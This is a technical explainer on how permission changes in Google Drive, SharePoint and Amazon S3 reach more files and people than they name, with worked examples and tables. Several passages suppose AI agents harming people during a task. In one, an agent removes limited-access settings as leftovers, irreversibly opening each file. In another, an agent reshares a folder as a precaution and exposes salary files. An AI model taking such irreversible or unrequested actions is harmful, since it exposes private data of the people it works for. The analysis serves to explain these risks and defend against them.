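# Sharing and permission changes that expose more than the object they name

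## What a permission change names and what it reaches

Access control determines who may do what with the things a computer system holds. File-sharing services, cloud storage, code-hosting sites and company networks all depend on it. People change its rules during ordinary work when they share a folder with a colleague, open a storage bucket to a partner's software, give a new employee a role, or publish a code repository. Each change names one object but often exposes much more, because the platform combines the new rule with existing folder structures, group memberships and older rules. AI agents, which are programs that use language models and software tools to carry out tasks, now make such changes on people's behalf, usually with less information than a person at a screen would have.

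### The parts of an access rule

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for writing access rules. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that a rule sets out who (the principal) can do what (the action) on which target (the resource), and under what conditions.

A principal is whoever can receive access: a person, a group, a service account (an account that belongs to a program), or everyone who holds a certain link. A February 2025 copy of Google's *REST Resource: permissions* lists four kinds for Google Drive: a user, a group, a domain (everyone in an organisation) and anyone. A resource is anything access applies to, such as a file, a storage bucket or a code repository. A container is a resource that holds other resources, as a folder holds files. Most products bundle actions into roles. In Drive, for example, a Viewer can open a file and an Editor can also change it.

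A grant is a stored rule that lets a principal take certain actions on a resource. Many systems keep a resource's grants in a list, with one line for each user or group and its rights. The list doesn't show everyone who has access, because two mechanisms extend access to users it doesn't name.

Under inheritance, a grant on a container also applies to what is inside it. According to Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*, anyone with access to a Drive folder has at least the same level of access to everything inside it, except limited-access folders, which do not inherit their parent's grants.

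Group membership can also widen access. A grant to "Finance team" applies to whoever is in the group at the time. When the personnel office adds a new accountant to the group, the accountant can open the team's files, even though nobody has changed the files or their access lists.

Effective access is what a principal can do once the platform has combined all grants, inheritance, memberships and denials. In an example from Google's guide for Drive developers, Alex is a commenter on a shared drive, and an app then makes Alex a writer on one file in it. Alex's effective role is writer for that file and still commenter for the rest. Rules can also reduce access. *AutoCedar* (2026) defines a Cedar policy as a set of rules that permit and rules that forbid.

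It is hard to tell by eye what a permission change reaches. Google tells users of shared drives that "it can be confusing trying to tell who can access a file or folder". Under the older rules for My Drive, a user's personal storage area, two people with access to the same folder could see different lists of files in it.

### Access as a set, reach as a difference

Effective access can be defined more exactly as a set *A* of triples of the form (principal, action, resource), such as (Tom, read, timetable). *A* contains every triple, for all principals, that the platform would allow at a given moment after taking all grants, inheritance, memberships and denials into account. In 1971 the computer scientist Butler Lampson introduced the access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permitted actions in the cells. *A* is the same table written as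 a list.

The form works for very different products. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a single Google system that stores and evaluates access lists for hundreds of services, including Calendar, Cloud, Drive, Maps, Photos and YouTube. When a rule depends on a condition, such as the time of day, a cautious count includes the triple if the condition could be met.

Now suppose that someone makes a change. Write *A*₀ for the set before it and *A*₁ for the set after it. The reach of the change is

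reach = *A*₁ \ *A*₀

that is, every triple present afterwards and absent before. Triples that were in *A*₀ and are missing from *A*₁ are access that the change took away. One request can do both. In Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's online services, the call that shares a file or folder has an optional setting called retainInheritedPermissions. If the caller sets it to false the first time someone shares an item, Microsoft explains, the service removes all the item's existing permissions while it adds the new one.

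Because the definition compares two states of the system, it also covers changes that don't look like permission changes. Dragging one folder into another in Drive applies the new parent's grants to every file in the moved folder, so the move has a reach even though the person who made it never opened a sharing screen. Adding somebody to a group also has a reach.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) uses similar arithmetic, but to decide whether an AI agent may make a particular call. The framework starts with the resources the call needs, subtracts those the agent's permissions cover, and allows the call only if nothing remains. Resources form a tree in which each parent includes its children, so a person who grants write permission on the calendar year 2026 names one resource but allows changes to every month and day in it.

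### Three files and one request

Anna is organising an office move. Her folder "Office move" holds a timetable, price quotes from competing removal firms, and a list of staff home addresses. Tom works for one of the firms and needs the timetable. Anna shares the folder with him as a Viewer.

The request contains a folder, an email address and a role. Counting only read access to files, its reach is three triples: (Tom, read, timetable), (Tom, read, quotes) and (Tom, read, addresses). Anna meant to share the timetable, but Tom can now also read his competitors' prices and her colleagues' home addresses.

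A rule of thumb such as "sharing a folder shares its files" is not enough to determine what every permission change exposes, though it would have caught this case. Every request in the table has the same form (the same folder, one address, the Viewer role), but what was in place beforehand varies.

| Situation before the request | New triples for reading files |
|---|---|
| The three files lie directly in the folder and Tom has no access | 3 |
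| Tom can already read the timetable through an earlier share | 2 (quotes and addresses) |
| The addresses are in a limited-access subfolder | 2 (timetable and quotes) |
| Tom already belongs to a group that can read the whole folder | 0 |
| The folder also has a subfolder with 400 old leases | 403 |
| The address belongs to a group of 12 people, none with access | 36 |

In the row with the earlier share, the file Anna had in mind was already shared, so the request adds access only to the two files she did not mean to send. In the row with the limited-access subfolder, Tom can see in Drive that the subfolder exists but cannot open it, so a count that included folder names would be one higher. These cases differ in the folder tree, the group's member list and earlier grants, none of which appear in the request.

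### Four ways reach grows

A grant that names a container also reaches the resources inside it, because they inherit the permission. Sharing a folder is the standard case, and granting a role on a whole cloud project works the same way at a larger scale.

*More principals.* The resource may be a single file, but the recipient can include more principals than expected. This happens with groups, sharing links and built-in groups such as "Everyone", which the platform defines and whose members nobody in the organisation chose. In Drive's programming interface, the widest grant requires the least information. The caller must supply an email address to share with a user or group, and a domain name to share with a domain, but needs no further information about the recipient to share with anyone at all.

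*More content within one resource.* Many services keep earlier versions of a document. Suppose Anna pastes the home addresses into the timetable by mistake, deletes them, and then shares the file. In Google Docs, a person who cannot edit a file cannot see its version history, according to a September 2026 copy of Google's *Find what's changed in a file*. Tom as a Viewer would see only the clean text, but promoting him to Editor later would let him see the old drafts. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for company documents and sites, by default lets readers see the history too, so Tom could find the deleted addresses there with read-only access. Microsoft's *What permissions do I need for SharePoint versioning?* gives this as the general rule for the 2010, 2013 and 2016 server editions, and a newer Microsoft page on versioning also lists Read permission as enough. The owner of a Google document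 can delete its history before sharing it, but the bulk deletion leaves any version that someone has named. The largest example is a code repository, where publishing the current files can also publish years of earlier ones.

The triples can represent each old version as a separate resource or "read the history" as a separate action. Either way, the difference between *A*₁ and *A*₀ includes the old drafts, which a count of files would omit.

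A share can keep creating access after it is made. According to Google's help page on sharing folders, files added to a Drive folder later inherit the folder's permissions, and people who join a Google Group or Chat space later gain access to the folders shared with it. If Anna saves a draft redundancy plan in "Office move" in March, Tom can read it because the folder is already shared with him. Strictly, that triple belongs to the reach of saving the file, a change that names no recipient. In practice it is a consequence of the earlier grant, and anyone who assesses a grant on a folder or to a group should treat it as a standing rule as well as a list of today's triples. An expiry date limits this growth, but Drive offers one for folders only to eligible work and school accounts, and only with the Viewer role.

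These kinds of growth multiply each other. Sharing a folder of 40 files with a group of 25 people who previously had no access to them creates 1,000 new triples for reading alone, not counting old versions or later additions.

### What reach does not measure

Reach describes the access a change makes possible, and a large reach can be harmless. Sharing five thousand canteen menus with a whole company produces an enormous set of triples without causing a problem. A single triple may be a serious breach if it gives a stranger access to a file of home addresses. Assessing sensitivity requires a separate look at the content and who receives it.

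Reach also doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the access. Anna's request has the same reach even if Tom never opens the quotes. Access logs, where they exist, can help to show afterwards whether he did.

Reach also differs from what security staff often call the blast radius of a stolen credential, which is everything an attacker could do with one person's password or one program's key. Blast radius starts from one whole row of Lampson's table, including old access, while reach takes only the new entries, but from every row. The folder share makes the theft of Tom's password somewhat worse but hardly affects the theft of Anna's, since she could already read the files.

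An attacker can also use one permission to obtain the next, which is a much harder problem to analyze. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can decide, in general, whether a given user could ever acquire a given right to a given object. Their result covers every sequence of changes that the system's rules permit, whereas finding the reach of one specified change only requires comparing the states before and after it, which is always possible in principle for a finite list of users and files. The practical obstacles are a large tree, member lists that the caller may not have the right to see, and tools that return very little.

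### Why an agent's tools hide reach

An agent typically shares a folder by filling in a tool's fields and reading a text reply. Many of these tools come through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services, and Microsoft offers such a server for SharePoint. A June 2026 copy of Microsoft's *Work IQ SharePoint reference (preview)*, which warns that names and parameters may change, lists four required fields for the sharing tool: the identifier of a document library, the identifier of the item (a file or a folder), the recipients' email addresses, and a role. If the agent doesn't write a message, the invitation reads "Here's the file we're collaborating on", even when the item is a folder containing thousands of files.

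The replies are no more informative. The sharing call in Microsoft Graph returns a permission object for each recipient, with a name, a role, an identifier and a few settings. If the call partly succeeds, the reply is more detailed, but the details are about notifications that failed to go out. The caller can learn that Helga's notification wasn't sent, but not what Helga can now open. Google's *Method: permissions.create*, in a November 2026 copy, describes a Drive call that names one item and returns one new permission. Unless the caller asks for more, permission replies in Drive contain only a few fields, such as the kind of recipient and the role.

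To transfer ownership of a file with the same Drive call, the caller must set an extra parameter, which Google requires "as an acknowledgement of the side effect". The call could require a similar parameter for the side effect of sharing a folder, but it does not.

Each of these replies correctly confirms that the grant exists. But a language model works from its training and the text in front of it, and that text has no information about the folder's contents unless an earlier call fetched them. The agent sees that the request succeeded and that the role is the one the user asked for, so it reports that the job is done. In a simulated workspace in *ClawsBench* (2026), one agent told its user that it had "shared the entire folder" with two colleagues.

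Even an agent that tries to check what a permission change reaches will find the tools limited. Microsoft's tool for listing a folder returns the top 20 items and has no documented parameter for fetching the rest. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool that lists the permissions of one file at a time. According to Microsoft's *Permission resource type*, the service does not return the property that would identify the container a permission comes from when the item is in a company document library. An agent could still gather much of this information with many calls, but nothing in the sharing tool prompts it to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 incidents and exploits, concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call will do to a filesystem. Most of its cases involve overwriting and deletion, so the conclusion may not hold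 for sharing.

People using the sharing dialog know only a little more than an agent about what they are exposing. Google's instructions for sharing a Drive folder cover selecting the folder, entering an address, choosing a role, deciding whether to notify the recipient, and pressing Send. They don't mention a list of the files inside or a count of the people in a group. The person's extra knowledge comes from outside the dialog. Anna made the folder, and she may remember the addresses. An agent that found "Office move" through a search may have only its name and identifier.

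## Shared folders and sites: how access passes to everything inside

Google Drive and Microsoft's SharePoint both pass a folder's permissions down to the files and subfolders inside it, but they treat restricted subfolders differently. When someone shares the parent folder in Drive, the new people still can't open a limited-access subfolder. In SharePoint, sharing the parent folder with the ordinary Share button also gives them access to restricted subfolders.

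### The rule in Google Drive

A person's role on a Drive file is the higher of two roles: the one that the file's own grants give them, and the one they hold on the folder that contains it. The same comparison determines their role on that folder, and so on up to the top of the tree. If Viewer ranks below Commenter and Commenter below Editor, the rule for a person *p* and an item *x* is

role(*p*, *x*) = max( direct(*p*, *x*), role(*p*, parent of *x*) )

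where direct(*p*, *x*) is the highest role that *x*'s own access list gives *p*, by name or through a group.

A grant on a single file can raise a person's access above what the folder or shared drive gives, but it can't lower it. For example, Alex, a commenter on a shared drive, could become a writer on one file in it. But if Mira is an Editor on a folder, making her a Viewer on one budget file inside it would have no effect, because the higher role, Editor, still applies.

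When someone tries to reduce an item's inherited access on the Drive website, Google prompts them to change the permissions of the whole parent folder instead. Pagryzinski's *Clearer Access Rules for Google Drive Shared Folders*, a notice for a school district, tells staff to expect a confirmation box warning that removing a person from the file also removes them from the folder. If the user accepts, the person loses access to the folder and everything they could open only through it, even though the user asked to change only one file. According to Google, a program that tries to remove inherited access through the programming interface gets an error instead of a prompt.

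Google's *Stop, limit, or change sharing* seems to contradict the rule that items in a shared folder always inherit its permissions. The page states that rule, but it also says that setting a file's general access to "Restricted" lets only people with access open it and overrides the parent folder's permissions. General access controls who can get in without a named grant, for example through a link, so "Restricted" may well remove that kind of access but leave the folder's named readers in place. Relying on it to hide a file from those readers is risky without first testing it from a second account.

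### Limited-access folders

The one exception to the rule is the limited-access folder. Its parent's grants stop at its edge, so the formula for it becomes

role(*p*, *x*) = direct(*p*, *x*)

and everything inside it inherits from it in the usual way. The folder's owner in My Drive, or the managers of a shared drive (storage that belongs to an organisation and not to one person), can always open it. Everyone else needs a grant on the folder itself.

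People who can open the parent folder but not the limited-access folder normally see its name in grey. In Google's desktop app, they don't see the folder. In a shared drive, only managers can turn limited access on or off. In My Drive, editors can also do this if the setting "Editors can change permissions" is on.

The sharing window may also show a list headed "Access removed", which names people and groups whose access to the parent doesn't carry over to this folder. Google warns that the other lists override this one, so it doesn't block everyone it names. If Tom is listed under "Access removed" but belongs to the Finance group, which still has access, he can open the folder.

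Turning limited access off restores inheritance, and everyone with access to the parent can then open the folder.

### What a program can read and set

In Drive's API, a program creates a limited-access folder by setting its *inheritedPermissionsDisabled* field to true. Setting the field to false restores the permissions inherited from the parent folder.

The field *permissionDetails.inherited* shows whether a permission comes from a container. One person can have two entries on the same file, such as an inherited Viewer role and a direct Editor role. In a shared drive, the field *inheritedFrom* gives the container's identifier, according to a 2025 copy of Google's sharing guide. In My Drive, Google fills in only the inherited flag and the kind of permission, so these fields show that access is inherited but not which folder it comes from.

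A program can also misread a limited-access folder. For a person who can see the folder but not open it, the interface returns the role "reader" with an extra value, view=metadata. A program that checks only the role would count that person as a reader. If the program itself can't access the contents, its request to list them returns an empty result, as it would for an empty folder.

The third field, *enforceExpansiveAccess*, is set on a request, not on a folder. "Expansive access" is Google's name for the rule that access to a folder extends to everything inside it. Developers could set the parameter to true to try this behaviour before it became compulsory. Google deprecated the parameter on 25 February 2026 because, according to Google's *Class PermissionsResource.DeleteRequest*, all requests now use the expansive rules. The developer guide to limited access presents the parameter as a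 choice, so someone who reads only that guide could wrongly conclude that the old behaviour is still the default.

### How Drive changed between 2025 and 2026

Shared drives already worked this way, but My Drive used to allow exceptions for single items. A user could change a person's role on one file and choose "Update item only", which left that person's role on the folder unchanged. Someone could then be an Editor of a folder but only a Viewer of one file in it, and be unable to see another.

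Google (2025) announced in February 2025 that limited-access folders were generally available and that the older option would end. Google's *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions* (2025) set the date at 22 September, when "Update item only" began to disappear from the sharing window. Enforcement for outside software came later and on different dates, so a script that worked in one company in spring 2026 could have failed in another. CloudM, which sells a tool for moving company files into Drive, told customers that Google would enforce the rule from mid-February 2026 but had given CloudM until mid-March. *Required Google Update*, from AODocs, whose document system runs on Drive, gave 15 May 2026 as the expected start.

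Many files still had old restrictions at that point. Google's *Migration update on restricted access items* (7 April 2026) announced that Google would convert them all to limited access without changing who could open them. The University of Michigan's *Migration update for legacy restricted access files in Google Drive* later reported that the conversion was complete. Owners can find the affected items by searching Drive for `owner:me is:limitedaccess`.

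According to Google's 2025 announcement, sharing or unsharing the parent folder after the conversion no longer changes who has access to a converted item. Someone who could read a converted file therefore keeps that access after being removed from the folder.

If someone turns off limited access on a converted file, nobody can restore it, because users can apply the setting only to folders and only Google can apply it to a single file. The file goes back to inheriting access from its folder. To restrict it again, the owner would have to create a limited-access folder and move the file there. An agent that removed these settings as leftovers could open each file to everyone with access to its parent folder, with one irreversible change per file.

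### Moving a file into a shared folder

According to Google's *Moving content from Drive shared folders*, an item that moves to a new folder loses the permissions it inherited from its old folder, keeps those that someone gave it directly, and inherits those of the new folder.

Suppose Ali and Bea have direct access to a file, and the file is in a folder that Ali and Carl can read. All three can open it. Someone then moves the file to a folder that only Dana can read. Ali and Bea keep their direct access, Carl loses his access, and Dana gains access. The reach of the move is the one triple it adds, (Dana, read, file).

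Moving a folder into a shared folder gives the shared folder's readers access to the files inside it. If the moved folder holds 200 files and the shared folder has 30 readers who previously had access to none of them, each reader gains access to 200 files, or 6,000 new grants of access in total. In Google Drive, limited-access subfolders keep that setting when the folder containing them moves between My Drive and a shared drive, or from one shared drive to another.

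Google warns users before they move a file from a shared folder to My Drive, since other people may lose access. Moving a file into a widely shared folder can instead give more people access.

Some owners relied on turning off "Editors can change permissions and share", which stops editors from sharing a file directly, but this setting now protects files in shared folders less than it did. Until September 2025, a change to a shared folder's access applied to such a file only if the file's owner made the change. Since then, as the University of Michigan explained to its staff, changes made by other people also apply. Google started putting limited access on files that already had the setting off on 8 October 2025, but not on files whose owners turned it off after that date.

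### Inheritance and unique permissions in SharePoint

A SharePoint site contains document libraries, which contain folders and files. OneDrive accounts for work or school store their files in SharePoint, so they have the same structure. By default, each level inherits permissions from the one above. A new library has a single access list at its root, and every file and folder in it uses that list.

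An item with unique permissions has its own permission list instead of using its parent's. A user can stop inheritance deliberately with the Stop Inheriting Permissions command, but it can also happen automatically. Microsoft explains that when a user shares a single document, SharePoint breaks inheritance for that document, copies the inherited permissions onto it, and adds the new recipients. Microsoft's *Sharing SharePoint folder items with unique permissions* lists creating an anonymous guest link as another cause.

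Suppose five people can read a library and one of them shares a price list in it with Tom. The price list now has its own permissions, which cover six readers. If an administrator later gives a seventh person access to the library, that person can read everything else there but not the price list, because changes to the library's permissions no longer apply to it.

Unique permissions are therefore a poor sign that an item is sensitive. SharePoint gives that status both to the price list, which somebody opened to one more person, and to a salary folder that somebody closed to most of the staff.

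A library can hold up to 50,000 separate access lists, but Microsoft recommends staying under 5,000 for good performance. It therefore advises users to share folders rather than individual files. Sharing 10,000 files one at a time creates 10,000 lists, while putting them in one folder and sharing the folder creates one. A folder with more than 100,000 items can no longer be given its own list, so Microsoft suggests sharing a folder that will grow large early, ideally while it is empty. This advice is sound for performance, but it steers people towards the kind of share that exposes the most, and a person who shares an empty folder can't check what it will contain.

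A file with unique permissions also keeps them when someone moves it into another folder, because Microsoft chose not to restore inheritance automatically, for security reasons. In Drive, a moved file takes on the grants of its new folder unless it has one of the converted restrictions.

### Sharing a folder reaches items with unique permissions

Sharing a folder also opens the closed subfolders inside it, although the price-list example might suggest otherwise. The older sharing window, in what Microsoft calls the classic experience, had a box labelled "Share everything in this folder, even items with unique permissions", which users could clear. Microsoft states that in modern SharePoint, sharing a folder always includes those items and the user cannot change this.

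This seems to clash with Microsoft's statement that changes to a parent don't apply to an item that has stopped inheriting. Both can be true if the Share command adds the new recipient to the folder's own permission list and to each separate list below it. The subfolder would then still have unique permissions, with one more name on its list. Microsoft describes the operation as only adding access, so someone who can already edit a file can still edit it after its folder is shared with them for viewing.

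The Share button includes items with unique permissions, which is useful when colleagues have shared files individually over the years. If they have done this with 40 of a folder's 300 files, all 40 have unique permissions, and a button that skipped them would leave a new team member without 40 ordinary files for no visible reason. But SharePoint doesn't distinguish these files from items that someone gave unique permissions on purpose, so the button includes those too.

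*External Guest Access to SharePoint Online sub folder with restricted permissions* (Scrivner, 2026) describes a May 2026 case in which a folder was shared with an outside guest. The guest could view the contents of a subfolder that had stopped inheriting permissions, even though its permission list contained only two groups and neither included the guest. A moderator on Microsoft's support forum replied that this was expected behaviour. For a layout with six subfolders meant for the guest and two that were not, the moderator advised removing the guest and any sharing links from the parent folder, sharing the six subfolders separately, and then checking the guest's access with SharePoint's Check Permissions tool.

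In their first reply, the moderator also recommended stopping inheritance on the restricted subfolder. Scrivner said inheritance had already stopped, so that step alone doesn't protect the subfolder the next time someone shares the parent folder.

### Other ways to grant access in SharePoint

Microsoft Graph appears to behave like the modern Share button. Holvoet (2024), in *How to avoid parent pushing their own permissions to child*, reported that permissions set on a folder through Graph also reached subfolders with broken inheritance, and asked how to turn this off. In an October 2024 forum answer, a Microsoft representative said that Graph's sharing request has no parameter for it. Developers who depend on this behavior should test it again. The *retainInheritedPermissions* setting in the same request does not stop it, because that setting concerns the permissions already on the shared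 item, not the restricted folders inside it.

An August 2025 answer in *Issue with Sub Folder Permission Inheritance Not Breaking Properly* (2025) describes a way to bypass the modern Share button. The user opens Manage Access for the folder, goes to Advanced Settings, grants the permission there and clears the old checkbox. Microsoft's instructions for the permissions page include the same checkbox, but only for folders. According to those instructions, items in a library inherit its new settings unless they have unique permissions.

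| How someone grants the access | Does it reach a subfolder with unique permissions? |
|---|---|
| Share button on a folder, modern SharePoint | Yes, with no option to prevent it |
| Sharing request for a folder through Microsoft Graph | Yes, according to Holvoet's report and the reply of October 2024 |
| Permissions page for a folder, box ticked | Yes |
| Permissions page for a folder, box cleared | No |
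| New permission on the whole library | No |

It follows from the table that giving a group access to an entire library can expose less of a folder's contents than sharing that one folder would. Working out what a SharePoint grant exposes requires knowing which command made it, as well as the folder, the recipient and the role.

An older programming method, ShareObject, may offer the missing choice. It has a true-or-false parameter named *propagateAcl* (ACL stands for access control list), but Microsoft's *Web.ShareObject method* lists the parameter without defining it, so the name only suggests what it does.

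"Delete unique permissions", another misleadingly named command on the permissions page, can give more people access to an item. It removes the item's own permission list and makes the item inherit from its parent again. If a subfolder was stricter than its parent, everyone who can open the parent can then open the subfolder too.

### One folder in both products

A folder named Launch holds 300 ordinary files and a restricted subfolder, Salaries, with 12 more. The owner shares Launch for viewing with a group of 50 people. Eight of them can already read the 300 files, and none of the 50 can read Salaries.

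In Drive, Salaries is a limited-access folder, so the new grant stops at its edge. The eight gain nothing. The other 42 gain 300 files each:

42 × 300 = 12,600 person-file pairs

In SharePoint, Salaries has unique permissions and the owner uses the modern Share button. The 42 gain the same 12,600 pairs, but the grant also reaches the salary files, which none of the 50 could read before:

12,600 + (50 × 12) = 13,200 person-file pairs

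| Product and method | Each of the 42 gains | Each of the 8 gains | Total new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, Salaries is a limited-access folder | 300 files | 0 files | 12,600 |
| SharePoint, modern Share button | 312 files | 12 files | 13,200 |
| SharePoint, permissions page with the box cleared | 300 files | 0 files | 12,600 |

A reviewer might leave out the eight people because they "already had access" to Launch and count only the 42 newcomers, which gives 42 × 312 = 13,104. That count misses 96 pairs in which one of the eight gains access to a salary file.

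The mistake gets worse as more of the group already has access. If all 50 people could already read the 300 files, a reviewer who looked only at Launch would conclude that sharing it again changes nothing. By Microsoft's description of modern sharing, the only change would be that all 50 could also read the 12 salary files. An agent told to make sure the launch team can open the folder might share it again as a precaution, thinking this harmless, and expose the salaries.

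To avoid this, the owner can keep Salaries outside Launch, or put the 300 files in their own subfolder and share only that. In Drive, the limited-access setting is enough to keep Salaries out of this share.

### Predictability and the loss of exceptions

Google defends its rule as making access "consistent and predictable". According to CloudM, Google's user research found that people were confused when only some members of a team could see items in a folder, with no sign of why.

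The rule also makes exposure easier to work out. Anyone who can open Launch can open everything in it except what a limited-access setting blocks, so a reviewer looking for restrictions has to check only the subfolders and any converted files. Under the old My Drive rule, any of the 312 files could have been closed to some of the folder's readers, so the reviewer would have had to inspect each one. Direct grants on single files still matter, but they can only give more people access.

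The rule against removing inherited access from individual files creates extra work for organisations that need different readers for each file. *Drive Inheritance* (Curtin, 2026) describes a school system's storage for pupils' special-education and health plans. All staff could view the top folder, but a script removed the inherited access from each plan so that only the staff who worked with that child could see it. The script had worked for about six years when, in March 2026, Curtin reported that the removal was failing with an error that pointed to limited access instead. Under the new rule, each group of plans with the same readers needs its own limited-access folder.

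AODocs lost a similar capability. Its software could set access by a document's type or its stage in an approval process, so a contract could have different readers as a draft and after signature. It can no longer apply such rules to single files in a visible Drive folder. For one kind of library, AODocs hid the folder structure in Drive by default. For another, it stopped applying later changes under these rules. AODocs and CloudM both have a commercial interest, but their account of the restriction on single files agrees with Google's documentation.

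The standard workaround is to put the file in its own subfolder and limit access to that subfolder. CloudM does this automatically when it transfers files from SharePoint and other systems. For example, it puts a spreadsheet named Confidential-Budget.xlsx in a folder named _Confidential-Budget.xlsx, which appears grey to colleagues without access. They can't open the folder, but they can read its name, which can itself reveal confidential information. CloudM gives "Redundancy-Plans-2026" as an example and recommends renaming such items before the transfer. Users who don't own the parent folder may be unable to change its settings, in which case Google suggests moving the file to a folder they do own.

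Drive's rule prevents accidental exposure better than SharePoint's. It allows fewer exceptions, but a limited-access folder stays restricted when somebody shares its parent. In SharePoint, a colleague's routine share can remove a folder's restrictions without warning its owner. The risk in Drive comes mostly from older habits and scripts. A program that puts a confidential file in a shared folder and then tries to remove the inherited readers will now fail at the second step, after those readers have gained access. It has to create the limited-access folder first and put the file directly in it.

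## Cloud storage: bucket and account settings that override a file's own

Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage hold files for websites, programs and backups. In each, an administrator can set access rules for a whole store of files, and usually for every store in an account. These rules can override a file's own setting, opening a file to the whole internet even though its access list includes only its owner, or blocking public access to a file whose list allows everyone.

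### Overrides and dormant grants

An override is a rule on a container that determines access to the items inside it, regardless of their own settings. It can make a file public when it looks private, or block public access to a file that looks public. Inheritance in Google Drive, by contrast, only adds to the access that a file's own grants give.

An override that blocks public access to files usually leaves the files' own settings in place. A file may still have a grant that lets everyone read it, but the grant has no effect while the override is on. If someone removes the override, the grant takes effect, even though nobody has edited the file or its access list. The effects of removing an override therefore include making such files public.

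### How S3 combines its rules

S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps files, which it calls objects, in buckets. Each bucket belongs to an AWS account. Permission to read an object can come from three places. An identity policy lists what a particular user or role may do. A bucket policy lists who may do what with the bucket and its objects. An access control list (ACL) is an older, simpler list of grants on a bucket or a single object.

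When the user, the bucket and the object all belong to one account, a single permission from any of these is enough, unless one of the policies contains an explicit denial:

allowed = (no denial) and (identity policy allows, or bucket policy allows, or ACL allows)

AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) describes a user named Carlos whose identity policy gives him full access to a bucket named after him but denies him access to every bucket with "log" in its name. He can't save a file to his logs bucket, and couldn't even if that bucket's own policy allowed it. The same pattern would block him from a bucket named "catalogue". Because a denial overrides every permission, deleting a denial can give somebody access without adding a grant.

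Now suppose that a bucket holds a file called pay-review.pdf, whose ACL names only the owner. The bucket also has a policy that lets everyone read every object:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Principal": "*",
"Action": "s3:GetObject",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-bucket/*"
```

When a stranger requests the file, S3 finds no denial and the bucket policy allows the request, so the stranger gets the file. The ACL doesn't prevent this, because leaving someone off an ACL is not a denial. To make this one file private, the owner would have to add an explicit denial for it or move it to another bucket.

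The ACL is even less reliable on newer buckets, where ACLs are off by default. According to AWS's *Controlling ownership of objects and disabling ACLs for your bucket*, an ACL read on such a bucket shows full access for only the bucket's owner. The ACL for pay-review.pdf would show the same thing, even though anybody can download the file.

A bucket policy cannot always open every object in the bucket, because on buckets that still use ACLs, an object can belong to a different account, usually the one that uploaded it. AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request for an object operation* explains that the bucket's owner can deny access to such an object, but only the object's owner can grant it.

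AWS advises customers to turn ACLs off, but because of this limit, that clean-up step can expose more objects. It makes the bucket's owner the owner of every object in the bucket, so a public bucket policy then covers objects that other accounts uploaded and that it could not open before. Turning ACLs back on restores the old object ACLs, including any public ones that nobody removed. It does not restore a public ACL on the bucket itself because, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting*, the owner must reset that ACL before turning ACLs off.

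### The four Block Public Access settings

S3's Block Public Access overrides other permissions to close buckets to the public. A May 2026 copy of AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* describes its four separate settings.

| Setting | Effect on new public grants | Effect on public grants already stored |
|---|---|---|
| BlockPublicAcls | S3 rejects requests to set a public ACL, and uploads that include one | None |
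| IgnorePublicAcls | S3 accepts public ACLs but ignores them | S3 ignores them |
| BlockPublicPolicy | S3 rejects public bucket policies | None |
| RestrictPublicBuckets | S3 accepts a public policy but restricts the bucket | S3 restricts the bucket to AWS services and authorised users in the owner's account |

If only BlockPublicAcls and BlockPublicPolicy are on, a bucket that was already public stays public. If only IgnorePublicAcls and RestrictPublicBuckets are on, the public can't access the bucket, but users can still add public grants that would take effect if those settings were turned off.

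AWS recommends setting BlockPublicPolicy for the whole account, because if it is set only on a single bucket, someone with permission to edit that bucket's policy could add a rule that lets them turn the setting off.

RestrictPublicBuckets can also cut off people whom the owner meant to admit. In AWS's example, a bucket policy has separate statements admitting an AWS logging service, a partner's account, and everyone. The last statement makes the whole policy public, so S3 restricts the bucket and the partner loses access too. If the owner then deletes that statement, the policy is no longer public, S3 lifts the restriction, and the partner regains access. A reviewer would probably approve this edit as a tightening, even though it gives an outside company access it did not have just before.

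### What S3 counts as public

An ACL is public if it grants anything to AllUsers or AuthenticatedUsers, two built-in groups that include people outside the organisation. S3 treats a bucket policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values, such as a named account, a named private network or a range of internet addresses. For example, a policy that limits access to the network `vpc-91237329` is non-public, but replacing that value with `vpc-*`, which matches any network, makes the policy public.

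The test is strict about wildcards but allows large address ranges. S3 treats a range of IPv4 addresses as public only if it is broader than a "/8", a block of about 16.8 million addresses, so a bucket open to an entire /8 counts as non-public.

Block Public Access protects against public exposure, but it also allows sharing with a named outsider. If a bucket policy grants access only to one supplier's account, the supplier can still read the files with all four settings on. An administrator who relies on Block Public Access to keep data inside the company will miss this kind of sharing.

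### Bucket, account and organisation

Users can apply the four settings to an account, a bucket, or an access point (a separate entrance to a bucket, with its own policy), but not to a single object. When the settings differ between levels, S3 applies the strictest combination, so an administrator can't exempt one bucket from an account-level block by turning off the bucket's own block.

In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025) announced a level of control above the account: a company could attach one policy to all its accounts or to a group of them, and new accounts would inherit it. The policy controls all four Block Public Access settings together, and while it is in force nobody can change them for a single account.

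AWS keeps each account's earlier settings while the organisation's policy is in force. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 policies*, an account returns to them automatically if someone detaches that policy. An account that had no block of its own before will then have none, and its dormant grants will take effect again. The organisation's policy can also turn all four settings off. Because it overrides the accounts' own settings, attaching that version would apparently remove the account-level block from every account it covers, leaving only the blocks on individual buckets.

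### Six buckets and one switch

A company has six buckets in one AWS account and owns every object in them. All four S3 Block Public Access settings are on for the account. The marketing team wants to publish the photos in the bucket press-photos, but S3 rejects the public policy. An engineer looks up the error and turns off all four settings for the whole account.

| Bucket | Contents and stored grants | Bucket's own block | Files that become public |
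|---|---|---|---|
| press-photos | 200 photos, no public grant yet | Off | 0 |
| old-website | 4,000 files, with a policy that lets everyone read them | Off | 4,000 |
| customer-exports | 900 files, 12 of them with public ACLs | Off | 12 |
| partner-feed | 600 files, with a policy that lets a partner and everyone read them | Off | 600 |
| payroll-archive | 5,000 files, with a policy that lets everyone read them | On | 0 |
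| scans | 50 files with public ACLs, but ACLs are off for the bucket | Off | 0 |

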